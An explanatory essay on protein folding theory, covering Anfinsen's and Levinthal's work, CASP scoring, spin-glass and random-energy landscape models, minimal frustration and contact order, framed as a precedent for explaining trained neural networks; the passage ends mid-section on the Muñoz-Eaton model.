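# Protein folding theory and AlphaFold as a precedent for explaining trained neural networks

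## What is the protein folding problem?

The protein folding problem is the question of how the order of amino acids in a protein chain determines its three-dimensional shape. Proteins do much of the chemical and mechanical work in living cells, and most of them work only in the right shape. The problem dates from around 1960, when biologists obtained the first protein structures in atomic detail. *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the helices in these structures were packed together in irregular ways that nobody had expected.

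Two different bodies of work have answered parts of the problem. From the late 1980s, physicists built a statistical theory that explains how chains fold quickly by describing an energy landscape that slopes like a funnel towards one structure. Much later, AlphaFold, a neural network that DeepMind trained on known structures, accurately predicted the structures of particular proteins, which the theory had not done. This history may be relevant to explaining trained neural networks, because researchers there also have to decide how much to expect from general statistical theory and how much from models that learn from data.

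### Chains, shapes and free energy

The US National Library of Medicine, in *Protein Folding and the Thermodynamic Hypothesis, 1950-1962*, describes a protein as a chain made from about twenty kinds of amino acid. Every amino acid has the same root, which joins it to its neighbours, and a side group that gives it its own chemistry. Some side groups carry an electric charge. Others are oily, or hydrophobic, and tend to end up away from water. The order of the amino acids is the protein's sequence, and biochemists call each amino acid in a chain a residue.

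Many of the bonds along a protein's chain can rotate, so one sequence can take a vast number of shapes. A conformation is one particular three-dimensional arrangement of the chain. Proteins in water never stop moving, so the native structure is the conformation, or narrow family of conformations, in which a folded protein spends most of its time. Bowman (2024), in *AlphaFold and Protein Folding*, describes a protein as hopping at random among an enormous set of alternative structures, spending exponentially more time in those with lower energy. A conformation of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E includes the average effect of the surrounding water. At room temperature, an extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes a conformation ten times rarer.

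Any single unfolded conformation is therefore much rarer than the native one, but there are so many unfolded conformations that together they can be more common than it. Entropy measures the number of conformations in a state, and is S = k ln W for W equally likely ones. Free energy combines energy and entropy as F = E − TS, and the state with the lower free energy holds more of the molecules. Folding lowers the energy because the chain gains favourable contacts, but it also lowers the entropy because the chain loses its freedom to move. Raising the temperature T gives the entropy term more weight, so the proteins in egg white unfold as it cooks, and the egg white sets because they tangle.

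The two terms nearly cancel. Dill and colleagues estimate that the folded state is favored by only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole, while one hydrogen bond, a weak attraction that recurs all along the chain, contributes roughly 1 to 4. This margin is still enough for folded molecules to outnumber unfolded ones by thousands or millions to one. But it makes a native structure hard to calculate from the forces between atoms. The answer depends on a small difference between large sums, so the calculation can't leave out any type of force.

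### Anfinsen's experiment and Levinthal's count

The classic evidence that a protein's sequence determines its native structure comes from experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, by Christian Anfinsen, a biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health. Four bridges between pairs of sulfur atoms hold the enzyme's chain together. The eight sulfur atoms can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, only one of which is native. Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Studies on the Principles That Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (1972), describes how his group broke the bridges, unfolded the chain in concentrated urea and let the bridges re-form with the urea still present. This produced a scrambled mixture with about 1 per cent of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. The group then removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, which allows bridges to break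 and re-form. In time the mixture became a uniform product that they could not distinguish from the native enzyme.

Nothing in the test tube except the chain itself could have determined which of the 105 possible pairings was right. This led Anfinsen to propose what he called the thermodynamic hypothesis, that a protein's native structure in its normal surroundings is the one that gives the whole system, protein and solvent together, the lowest free energy. The sequence therefore determines the structure in a given environment.

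Gambardella, Notari and colleagues (2022), in *The Anfinsen Dogma*, repeated the work and recovered at most about half of the unfolded enzyme's activity by exposing it to air alone, although textbooks often include a simpler version of the experiment in which air restores it fully. They reached full recovery only with a mixture that reshuffles the disulfide bridges, and they suspect that traces of mercaptoethanol had remained in Anfinsen's samples. They rightly still regard the principle as intact, because a reagent that shuffles bridges does not favour the correct ones. Dill and colleagues list insulin and a few other proteins as real exceptions to the principle, because their active form is a kinetic trap, meaning that the chain cannot escape to a conformation of lower free energy.

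Anfinsen's result concerns the structure a chain ends up in, and Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, asked how the chain could reach it in the time available. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give the standard form of his argument. A chain of 101 residues has 100 links between neighbours, and if each link can take three states, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, conformations. At 10¹³ conformations per second, trying them all would take about 10²⁷ years. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, and real proteins fold in seconds or less. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, assumes 10⁷⁰ conformations for a chain of 100 residues and 10⁻¹¹ seconds for each, which gives 10⁵² years. The inputs are rough enough that the two estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁵, but on either one, trying every conformation would take far longer than the age of the universe.

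Levinthal never thought that folding was impossible. According to the notes of his talk *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), he estimated that a protein of 150 residues has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations and could try at most about 10⁸ of them before it finished folding, so it could not find its native structure by blind search. He proposed that contacts between nearby residues form quickly and guide the rest of the chain. Landscape theory later gave a more general answer, that the whole landscape is biased towards the native structure.

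He also doubted that the native structure has to be the one of lowest free energy. His example was the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which refolds best at 37 °C but, once formed, remains stable up to 90 °C. A mutant form refolds only below 37 °C but is equally stable once formed. If the enzyme settled into the most stable state at each temperature, it should refold at any temperature where it remains stable. But the slow step turned out to be the joining of two folded chains, so the example is better evidence about assembly than about how a single chain folds. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) notes that the evidence has supported Anfinsen's lowest-energy hypothesis for many proteins, but that some proteins have several structures or no fixed one, and some do not always occupy their lowest-energy state.

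### Three questions under one name

Dill and colleagues split the folding problem into three, and much confusion about what anyone has "solved" comes from running them together.

The folding code is the thermodynamic question of which balance of forces, encoded in the sequence, makes one structure the stable one. The backbone is the same in every protein, so differences in structure must come from the side groups. Dill and colleagues argue that the hydrophobic ones matter most. Proteins have oily cores, and when experimenters jumbled a sequence but kept its pattern of oily and water-loving residues, it still folded as expected. This is a strong regularity, but it is far from a set of rules for deriving a structure from a sequence. Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Proteins Fold?*, contrast proteins with RNA, another chain molecule. In RNA, simple pairing rules between the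 units determine the local helices and loops, which contribute most of the energy. These then arrange themselves in space, so a scientist can work out the structure in stages, from the local pieces up. This doesn't work for proteins, because the stability of a local piece depends on everything packed around it. For example, Dill and colleagues mention "chameleon" segments, which form a helix in one protein and a flat strand in another.

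The kinetics of folding concerns the routes a chain takes from its unfolded state to its native structure, and why it folds so fast. Levinthal's count of possible conformations is part of this problem.

Structure prediction is the computational task of calculating the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. A method can use anything that helps, including the known structures of related proteins. It doesn't have to imitate the physical process of folding, and its predictions don't have to include an explanation.

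Karplus observed that a full account of the folding process would also predict the structure, since one could follow the chain to its final state. In 1997 he thought it more likely that prediction would come from the analysis of known structures, and he was right. But predicting a structure does not explain how the protein folds. Bouatta and colleagues liken a successful prediction method to a powerful new experimental technique, which supplies the structure but does not explain the folding process or resolve Levinthal's paradox. Bustamante and colleagues judge that AlphaFold has largely solved the prediction of structure from sequence, but that the folding code remains undefined and the process in dispute. Bowman objects to the word "solved" even for prediction, partly because a protein has many conformations and a predicted structure is usually just one.

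### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

Structure prediction has a large set of known structures and an agreed way to score new predictions, both of which are missing from the study of the folding code and the folding process.

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment, mostly by X-ray crystallography, which works out atomic positions from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. The archive grew over decades because, as Bowman explains, structural biologists had to deposit their structures when they submitted papers for review. Bustamante and colleagues give its size as nearly 250,000 structures. It favors proteins that hold still, because they are better suited to crystallography, and an entry normally records the chain's final shape but not the path that led there.

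Researchers test structure prediction methods at CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the biologist John Moult started in 1994 and which runs every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved but not published, or are about to solve. Research groups have about three weeks to predict the structures from the sequences, and the organisers then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Nobody outside the experimenters' laboratories has seen the structures, so no group can adjust its method to fit them. CASP began with 35 groups and 24 proteins; by 2006 it had over 200 groups and more than 100 proteins. Some targets resemble proteins in the archive of known structures, which predictors can use as templates. The hardest, called "free modelling" targets, have no detectable relative there. Bouatta and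 colleagues point out that a recent structure picked at random from the archive is easier to predict, on average, than most CASP targets.

The main accuracy score is the global distance test, GDT for short (in full, GDT_TS). Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and find the largest share of residues that they can bring within a given distance of the correct position. They do this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a typical bond between atoms), and average the results:

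GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on. A model with 40 per cent of its residues within 1 ångström, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 70. By Bouatta and colleagues' rule of thumb, 70 corresponds to the right overall fold, 90 to correct atomic detail, and anything above 95 is within the accuracy of the experiments. The score depends only on the final positions, so a method that simulated every step of folding would get the same score as one that looked up the structure of a closely related protein, if both produced the same coordinates.

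### Many parts, one arrangement

Proteins are a good test case for the general question of which systems statistics can explain. In *Science and Complexity* (1948), the mathematician Warren Weaver distinguished three kinds of problem. The first has only a handful of variables, and the older physics handled it well. The second, "disorganized complexity", has so many variables behaving so irregularly that averages become reliable, which is why the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though nobody can follow every molecule. Between them lies "organized complexity", in which a fair number of parts depend on one another in a definite way, so averaging over the parts loses the information one wants. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related point in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964). He argued that a theory of a complex system can often predict only the kind of pattern that will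 appear, not the particular event, because nobody can know all the facts on which the event depends. His main example was evolution by natural selection, which explains how species change but doesn't predict which species will arise.

A folded protein has features of both disorganized and organized complexity, in Weaver's terms. Its thousands of atoms are in constant random motion, so the statistical methods used for gases can describe some of its behaviour. Some of its chemical details hardly affect folding. Anfinsen's group attached long artificial chains to eight of the eleven amino groups of ribonuclease, unfolded the result, and found that it still folded back into an active enzyme. Yet the native structure is one definite arrangement, and it can depend on the whole chain. When the same laboratory cut the last 23 residues off a different enzyme, a nuclease of 149 residues, the remaining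 piece had 0.12 per cent of the normal activity, even though it contained every residue of the active centre.

There are therefore two kinds of success to look for. An ensemble prediction describes averages or typical behaviour across many conformations or many proteins, such as how fast chains of a certain kind tend to fold. A specific prediction describes one named protein, such as the positions of the atoms in ribonuclease. Hayek's argument gives reason to expect ensemble predictions from a theory of folding and to doubt that it will provide specific ones.

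A trained neural network raises the same issue. It turns an input, such as a sentence or a protein sequence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short on a set of examples. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes for a particular input. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation and still not understand what the network is computing. The analogy with proteins is imperfect, since a network has no native structure and did not evolve under natural selection for fast folding. The history of protein folding may still help to answer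 whether a statistical theory of how networks typically train could ever explain what one particular network does, or whether such explanations would have to come from models trained on many known answers, as accurate protein structures did.

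## How does energy landscape theory explain why proteins fold?

An energy landscape gives each conformation of a protein chain an energy, averaged over the surrounding water. Energy landscape theory explains folding by how these energies are distributed, without working out any one conformation in detail. Its main claim is that a chain folds quickly if its native structure lies far enough below the other conformations in energy, relative to how much their energies vary. The idea goes back to *Spin glasses and the statistical mechanics of protein folding* (Bryngelson and Wolynes, 1987), which applied to proteins the mathematics physicists had developed for disordered magnets.

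Very different protein sequences often fold to the same structure. Onuchic, Luthey-Schulten and Wolynes (1997), in *Theory of Protein Folding*, compare the enzyme adenylate kinase in pigs with the versions in a group of single-celled archaea. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the residues match, yet the enzyme has essentially the same structure and function. Some features of folding may therefore hold across many sequences, which would make statistics useful even though each protein has a particular sequence.

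### Spin glasses and frustration

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the interactions between atoms vary at random. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, which in simple models can only point up (S = +1) or down (S = −1). The energy of a pair of spins is −J × S₁ × S₂, where J describes their interaction. The pair has lower energy when the spins point the same way if J is positive, and when they point in opposite directions if J is negative.

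In a triangle of three spins with J = −1 for every pair, a pair contributes −1 to the energy if its spins point opposite ways and +1 if they point the same way. If the first spin is up and the second is down, the third has to match one of them, so the lowest possible total is −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, although three opposite pairs would give −3. Six of the eight possible arrangements tie for this lowest energy, and the other two (all up and all down) have energy +3. Physicists call this frustration, a conflict between interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once. *Frustration in Biomolecules* (Ferreiro, Komives and Wolynes, 2013) contrasts the triangle with a square grid, where the same interaction is not frustrated because alternating up and down spins satisfy every neighbouring pair.

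In a spin glass, J is positive for some pairs of spins and negative for others, at random, and these values stay fixed. A large spin glass has many arrangements with nearly the same low energy that differ from one another almost everywhere. Moving between them requires flipping many spins and passing through higher-energy arrangements, so the material may never settle when it cools. Ferreiro and colleagues note that all known methods for computing the lowest-energy arrangement take time that grows exponentially with the size of the magnet.

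A protein chain is similar. Some contacts between residues lower the energy and others raise it, and the sequence fixes which residues can meet. Because the residues are joined in a chain, bringing two oily ones together also brings their neighbours together, and contacts between those neighbours may raise the energy. Bryngelson and Wolynes noted that residues move through space, whereas spins sit at fixed positions.

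The full energy function of a protein was too complicated for them to analyse, so they replaced it with random energies that had the same statistical characteristics. They compared this to the physicist Eugene Wigner's use of random matrices to describe heavy atomic nuclei. Their method came from the physicist Bernard Derrida, who had shown that a model with completely independent random energies reproduces the main phases of a spin glass.

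### The random energy model

The random energy model describes a chain that has collapsed into a compact shape without reaching its native structure. The derivation here follows *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* (Schafer, Kim and colleagues, 2013) but sets Boltzmann's constant to 1, so temperature has units of energy and entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of conformations.

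If the chain has e^S₀ compact non-native conformations, their entropy is S₀. Each conformation's energy is a sum of many contributions, so the energies roughly follow a bell curve with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE. The spread ΔE is the ruggedness of the landscape. The model also assumes each conformation's energy is independent of the others, even when two conformations are nearly identical.

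The number of conformations near energy E is then about e^S₀ times the height of the bell curve there. Taking the logarithm, and dropping a small term, gives the entropy at that energy:

S(E) = S₀ − (E − Ē)² / (2ΔE²)

Low-energy conformations are rare, but the chain spends more time in each of them, in proportion to e^(−E/T). The most likely energy is the one that makes S(E) − E/T as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

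E(T) = Ē − ΔE²/T

Putting this energy back into the formula for S(E) gives the entropy at temperature T:

S(T) = S₀ − ΔE² / (2T²)

As the chain cools, it concentrates in fewer and fewer conformations. The entropy reaches zero at

Tg = ΔE / √(2S₀)

Zero entropy means that only one or a handful of conformations are left. Below the glass temperature, Tg, a chain gets stuck in a few arbitrary low-energy conformations. Bryngelson and Wolynes described this frozen phase by imagining a solution of many identical chains, each stuck in its own non-native conformation. They pointed out that the freezing is sudden because the model assumes independent energies, and that a model with correlated energies freezes more gradually.

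The energy at Tg is the lowest that a random chain can be expected to reach:

E_min = Ē − ΔE √(2S₀)

This is the lowest energy among the conformations that compete with the native structure. It is lower when the landscape is more rugged. It is also lower when there are more conformations, because more draws from a bell curve produce more extreme values.

The independence assumption is false for conformations that share most of their contacts. Bryngelson and Wolynes defended it by arguing that changing the state of one residue in a compact chain can bring very different parts of the chain together. According to Schafer and colleagues, later models that include correlations give similar characteristic temperatures. The assumption is therefore reasonable for estimating Tg. But it ignores how similar conformations are to one another, so it cannot describe a slope towards the native structure.

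### How deep the native structure must be

Now add a native structure with energy Ē − δE, so that it lies δE below the mean. Folding leaves the chain with very little freedom, so the simplest model treats the native structure as a single conformation with no entropy. Its free energy is then just its energy. The free energy of the non-native conformations is E − TS, which works out as

F(T) = Ē − ΔE²/(2T) − TS₀

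The folding temperature Tf is the temperature at which the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. Setting their free energies equal gives

δE = S₀Tf + ΔE²/(2Tf)

The definition of Tg means that ΔE² = 2S₀Tg², so

δE = S₀ (Tf + Tg²/Tf)

Dividing both sides by ΔE = Tg√(2S₀) gives the depth of the native structure in units of ruggedness:

δE/ΔE = √(S₀/2) × (Tf/Tg + Tg/Tf)

The bracket is smallest when Tf = Tg, where it equals 2. The native structure then lies ΔE√(2S₀) below the mean, exactly as deep as the best competitor. This is typical of random sequences, whose lowest conformation simply has the lowest of many random energies and becomes stable only at the temperature where the chain freezes. For a chain to fold while it can still move freely, Tf has to be well above Tg, so the native structure has to be deeper than chance would normally make it.

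For example, a chain of 60 residues with an entropy of 0.6 per residue has S₀ = 36, so √(S₀/2) is about 4.24. If Tf/Tg = 1.6, the bracket is 1.6 + 0.625 = 2.225, and the native structure must lie about 9.4ΔE below the mean. The lowest-energy structure of a random sequence lies √72 ΔE, or about 8.5ΔE, below the mean.

The length and temperature ratio in this example are realistic. *Toward an outline of the topography of a realistic protein-folding funnel* (Onuchic, Wolynes and colleagues, 1995) estimated the landscape of highly helical proteins from measurements on molten globules, which are compact but disordered states of a protein. A summary of that work by Wolynes, Onuchic and Thirumalai (1995) gives a ratio of 1.6 for a helical protein of 60 residues.

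The entropy of 0.6 per residue is less certain. In *Funnels, Pathways, and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, a synthesis of the theory, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues (1995) estimate that the backbone of a maximally compact chain has about 1.5 conformations per residue, which gives an entropy of only 0.4 per residue (ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4). With S₀ = 24, the native structure must lie 7.7ΔE below the mean, and the best competitor lies 6.9ΔE below it. The native structure must still be about 11 per cent deeper than the best competitor, because the ratio of the two depths, 1.11, is half of the bracket and does not depend on S₀.

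An extra 11 per cent makes a large difference this far into the tail of a bell curve. Under the model's assumptions, only about one random sequence in 100,000 would have a conformation that deep if S₀ = 36, or one in 6,000 if S₀ = 24. These odds are inferred from the formulas above and are only as reliable as the assumption that energies are independent.

Reviews often give a shorter formula, Tf/Tg ≈ (δE/ΔE)√(2/S₀), which leaves out the Tg/Tf term and is accurate only when the gap is large. For the example, it gives 2.2 instead of 1.6.

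### Minimal frustration

Bryngelson and Wolynes proposed the principle of minimal frustration to explain why proteins have a deep enough native structure when random sequences rarely do. Under this principle, natural sequences are selected so that the interactions in the native structure are largely compatible. In known structures, the helices and strands that form locally also fit the packing of the whole molecule. Bryngelson and Wolynes argued that without this compatibility, attempts to predict helices and strands from the sequence would fail badly. The biophysicist Nobuhiro Gō had already used a similar idea in his folding models.

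Bryngelson and Wolynes's 1987 model assumes minimal frustration. It gives every native interaction of a given type the same energy, lower than the average for non-native interactions of that type. The model therefore shows what follows if a protein is minimally frustrated, but not why a particular sequence would be. The theory attributes that to natural selection, since a protein that folds too slowly or into the wrong shape is useless to the cell. Selection only has to remove enough frustration for the protein to fold and stay folded. Ferreiro and colleagues argue that some of the remaining frustration is useful, for instance at sites where a protein binds to other molecules.

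Bryngelson and colleagues analyse simulations by Nicholas Socci and José Onuchic that illustrate the principle. Each chain had 27 beads of two types, A and B, on a cubic grid. Two beads that were neighbours on the grid but not along the chain contributed −3 to the energy if they were the same type and −1 if they were different. The most compact conformations are 3 × 3 × 3 cubes with 28 contacts, so the lowest possible energy is −84, reached when every contact joins two beads of the same type. The table shows the six sequences in order of Tf/Tg.

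| Lowest energy | Tf | Tg | Tf/Tg | Fastest folding time (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −84 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 16 |
| −84 | 1.285 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 20 |
| −82 | 1.15 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 23 |
| −80 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 52 |
| −80 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 93 |
| −76 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.82 | 97 |

The order of folding times exactly matches the order of Tf/Tg. Tg hardly varies, so most of the difference comes from Tf, which depends on how stable the native structure is. The first and third sequences differ by one bead, and changing it removed the last frustrated contact. Six short chains with two types of bead are weak evidence about real proteins, but they show the mechanism working in a model where the researchers could measure everything.

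In an unfrustrated sequence, most of the conformations just above the native one in energy share 18 to 26 of its 28 contacts, whereas in a frustrated sequence with four weak contacts, some share only 4 to 12. A chain that falls into one of these has to undo most of its structure before it can reach the native conformation.

The important energy gap is therefore the one between the native structure and the lowest-energy conformations that do not resemble it, which Bryngelson and colleagues call the stability gap. The gap between the two lowest conformations matters much less, because the second lowest is usually a slight variation on the native structure. Maximising the stability gap relative to the ruggedness is equivalent to maximising Tf/Tg, and researchers later used this criterion to fit energy functions for structure prediction.

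Computer science gives another reason to expect selection. Finding the lowest-energy conformation for an arbitrary sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the chain's length, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bryngelson and colleagues infer that some sequences cannot reach their lowest free energy in a reasonable time, whether in a computer or in water. This result concerns the worst cases, so natural proteins could still be among the easy ones. It does not, on its own, rule out the alternative to selection, that proteins fold into structures that do not have the lowest free energy.

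Shakhnovich and Gutin (1990), in *Implications of thermodynamics of protein folding for evolution of primary sequences*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked whether having one dominant fold is a rare property that evolution selected or a common one. Using methods from spin-glass theory, they calculated the probability that a random chain has a single fold that outweighs all the others. This probability rises rapidly as the temperature drops below a critical value. They concluded that a significant proportion of all possible sequences could have a dominant fold.

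The two results are compatible because a chain may be unable to reach its dominant fold. In the random energy model, a few conformations hold most of the probability below Tg, so many random sequences will have a dominant fold. But below Tg a chain takes extremely long to find it. Natural proteins need a fold that dominates at temperatures where the chain can still move between conformations. Shakhnovich and Gutin's result weakens any claim that evolution must have selected for a unique stable structure in itself. The stronger case for selection is that proteins also have to fold quickly.

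### The funnel and the folding barrier

To describe how a protein reaches its native structure, the theory needs a measure of how close a conformation is to that structure. A common choice is Q, the fraction of native contacts that the conformation contains. If native contacts are on average more favourable than others, the mean energy Ē(Q) falls as Q rises. The number of conformations with a given Q also falls, because many conformations have few native contacts but only the native structure has them all.

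The funnel diagram represents these two facts. Its depth shows the energy and its width shows the entropy at each level of similarity to the native structure. The unfolded chain is at the wide top and the native structure is at the narrow bottom. Ruggedness appears as bumps and pits in the walls, where a chain can get stuck for a while. A drawing in two or three dimensions can't represent a space with hundreds, so the funnel summarizes averages and doesn't show real paths.

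Accounts differ on who introduced the funnel. Some credit the biophysicist Ken Dill with introducing it in 1987. Leopold, Montal and Onuchic used the phrase "protein folding funnels" in the title of a 1992 paper, which the 1995 synthesis cites alongside work from 1989 to 1993 by several groups. The review *Biological physics by high-speed atomic force microscopy* instead credits the physicist Hans Frauenfelder with the idea of a rough, funnel-shaped landscape, based on his experiments on how myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, relaxes after binding carbon monoxide. Myoglobin was already folded in those experiments, so they are better evidence for the roughness than for the funnel.

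The random energy model can be applied separately at each value of Q. This gives the free energy along the funnel:

F(Q) = Ē(Q) − ΔE(Q)²/(2T) − T S₀(Q)

At high temperatures the entropy term dominates and F(Q) has a single minimum near the unfolded end. At low temperatures the only minimum is near the native structure. Around Tf there are two minima with a barrier between them. This fits the observation that many small proteins fold all-or-none, with hardly any molecules partly folded.

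The barrier exists because a protein's energy and entropy decrease at different rates during folding. Joining two distant parts of the chain restricts everything between them, which greatly reduces entropy, but other contacts lower the energy only once the parts are packed together. Onuchic and colleagues call the precise origin of the barrier subtle, and suggest that forces involving several residues at once may raise the barrier in real proteins.

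Wolynes and colleagues estimate that the molten globule of the 60-residue helical protein has about a quarter of its native contacts. They put the folding barrier at around 60 per cent of native contacts and its height at only about 3T, which would slow folding by a factor of about e³, or 20. The formulas above with S₀ = 36 imply that the unfolded chain loses about 22 units of entropy when it folds at Tf, so the drop in energy offsets most of this loss as the chain folds.

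The traps also slow the chain. At temperature T, a typical conformation lies ΔE²/T below the mean energy, so a chain has to climb about that far to escape. The escape time is roughly t₀e^(ΔE²/T²), where t₀ is the time for a large segment of the chain to move. This estimate fails at lower temperatures, where the chain is more likely to leave by a rare route with almost no barrier. At Tg, the escape time reaches t₀e^S₀, the time needed to search all the compact conformations one by one.

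The position of the glass transition along Q therefore affects how a protein folds. If the chain never becomes glassy, molecules take many different routes and the overall process has a single rate. In the 60-residue example, the transition comes at about Q = 0.71, after the barrier. Molecules take many routes for most of the folding, but only a few routes remain near the end, and these can include misfolded intermediates. If the chain becomes glassy before the barrier, a few particular routes control the whole process, and a small change in the sequence can alter it greatly.

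### The answer to Levinthal

Levinthal's count of conformations implies an impossibly long folding time only if the chain searches them at random. Bryngelson and colleagues compare such a search to looking for the single hole on a flat golf course. They add that the same argument would prove that crystals can never form, since a crystal must also reach one arrangement among a vast number.

On a funnel-shaped landscape, every step of the search is biased toward the native structure. Native contacts are more favourable on average, so they tend to last longer than wrong ones, and a chain can keep part of the right structure while the rest forms. Schafer and colleagues state that the folding time of a minimally frustrated chain with a large enough Tf/Tg grows as a power of the chain length N. For a random chain whose lowest-energy conformation is a compromise between conflicting interactions,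 it grows exponentially with N.

This explanation depends on the temperature. Below Tg, escaping from a trap takes as long as an exhaustive search, so Levinthal's problem returns even though the landscape still slopes towards the native structure. A protein avoids this problem only if its native structure is already stable at a temperature where the traps are shallow compared with the thermal energy.

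The funnel allows for the early local contacts that Levinthal proposed as guides, but it doesn't require any particular contacts to form first. Karplus wrote in 1997 that, without great exaggeration, the view of folding had gone from "impossible" to "obvious". This is fair for the general question of how proteins can fold quickly at all, but whether a given protein has a funnel, and what lies at the bottom of it, are separate questions.

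### What the theory leaves out

Bryngelson and colleagues use the term "self-averaging", from the physics of disordered materials, to mark the limits of a statistical description. A property is self-averaging if nearly every member of a group has close to the average value. Every piece of brass has its own arrangement of copper and zinc atoms, but pieces with the same composition have almost the same hardness and density, so measuring the density of one piece gives approximately the density of the others.

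Most chains with the length and amino acid composition of hen lysozyme, an enzyme that cuts the sugar chains in bacterial walls, would probably collapse to about the same size, but almost none could cut sugar chains. In Socci and Onuchic's simulations at moderate to high temperatures, different sequences collapsed in nearly the same time but folded at very different rates.

Ensemble predictions work for self-averaging properties, but the native structure is not one of them. Garel, Orland and Pitard acknowledge in *Protein Folding and Heteropolymers* that the method often has to average over all possible disordered chains and cannot handle one fixed sequence, which makes its connection with biology "rather tenuous". They still think the method is useful for relating folding to other unusual transitions in disordered matter.

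The basic theory has four parameters: the entropy S₀ of the non-native conformations, the ruggedness ΔE, the depth δE of the native structure, and the temperature T. Tg and Tf follow from the first three. The funnel adds how the energy, entropy and ruggedness change with Q. None of these parameters describes a particular structure. Two proteins with the same values would have the same folding temperature and the same barrier, even if one were a bundle of helices and the other a stack of flat strands. Q is defined by comparing a conformation's contacts with those in the native structure, so calculating it requires already knowing that structure.

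## What did landscape theory get right, and which inputs did it need?

Landscape theory's best results for individual proteins came from calculations that started with the known native structure and worked out how the chain reaches it. These calculations were tested on small proteins. Most proteins with fewer than 100 residues fold all-or-none (two-state folding), so experimenters can measure a single rate for the whole process. *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length* (Plaxco, Simons and colleagues, 2000) notes that the fastest of these proteins fold a million times faster than the slowest.

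### Contact order

Theorists had proposed that the folding rate depends on the length of the chain, the stability of the native structure, or its topology, meaning the way the chain winds through space. Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates*, tested all three ideas on twelve small proteins with published folding rates. They narrowed 22 proteins to these twelve by leaving out close relatives and rearranged versions of the same protein, so that no single fold would dominate.

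To put a number on topology, they used relative contact order. This is the average distance along the chain between residues that touch in the native structure, as a fraction of the chain's length:

CO = (1 / (L × N)) × Σ ΔS

L is the number of residues in the chain, N is the number of contacts, and ΔS is the number of positions separating the two residues in a contact. Two residues are in contact if a non-hydrogen atom in one lies within 6 ångströms of a non-hydrogen atom in the other. Proteins made of helices have a low contact order, because residues in a helix touch others only a few positions away along the chain. Sheets often join distant parts of the chain, which raises the contact order.

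Proteins with a lower contact order folded faster. The correlation between contact order and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of 0.81, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). A fragment of the λ-repressor, a protein that binds DNA, has a contact order of 9.4 per cent and folds in about 0.3 milliseconds. Muscle acylphosphatase, an enzyme with a contact order of 21.2 per cent, takes more than 4 seconds. Stability (r = 0.13) and length (r = 0.20) had no significant correlation with the rate.

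The result partly surprised landscape theorists. Some had expected proteins with mostly long-range contacts to fold faster, because strong local contacts might make the landscape rougher or stabilise the unfolded chain. Others had expected local contacts to speed up folding, and the data supported them. Several theorists had also expected stability to be an important influence on the folding rate. Stability does affect the rate for a single protein as the solvent changes, and often among relatives with the same fold, but Plaxco and colleagues found no sign of this across different folds.

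Folding rates probably correlate with contact order because a chain loses entropy when distant residues come together, which also helps to create the folding barrier. Faísca, Travasso and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Protein Folding Rates Correlate with Metrics of Native Topology?*, simulated circular permutants, which are versions of a protein with the original ends joined and the chain cut somewhere else. This changes the contact order while removing other differences, such as stability. They concluded that the correlation arises because, in structures of high contact order, the conformations at the folding barrier have a contact order close to that of the native structure. Faísca and colleagues describe the original discovery as "serendipitous", and landscape theory contributed little to it, but the theory helped explain the correlation afterwards.

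### Calculating rates from a native structure

Muñoz and Eaton (1999), in *A simple model for calculating the kinetics of protein folding*, went further and calculated the folding rates. Their model has only two contributions to the free energy. Fixing a backbone link in its native position raises the free energy by reducing entropy, and each native contact lowers it. Every link is either native or non-native, and two residues can form a contact only if all the links between them are native.

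The model also assumes that native structure grows in only a few continuous stretches. A chain of 101 residues with two states per link would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conformations. Allowing at most one native stretch leaves 5,051 of them, and allowing up to two leaves about 4 million. A computer can add up the free energies of all the conformations with a given number of native links, which gives a curve of free energy against progress towards the native structure. The rate follows from treating folding as random motion along that curve. This step came from landscape theory, where simulations of simplified proteins had shown that motion along a single coordinate could reproduce their folding rates.

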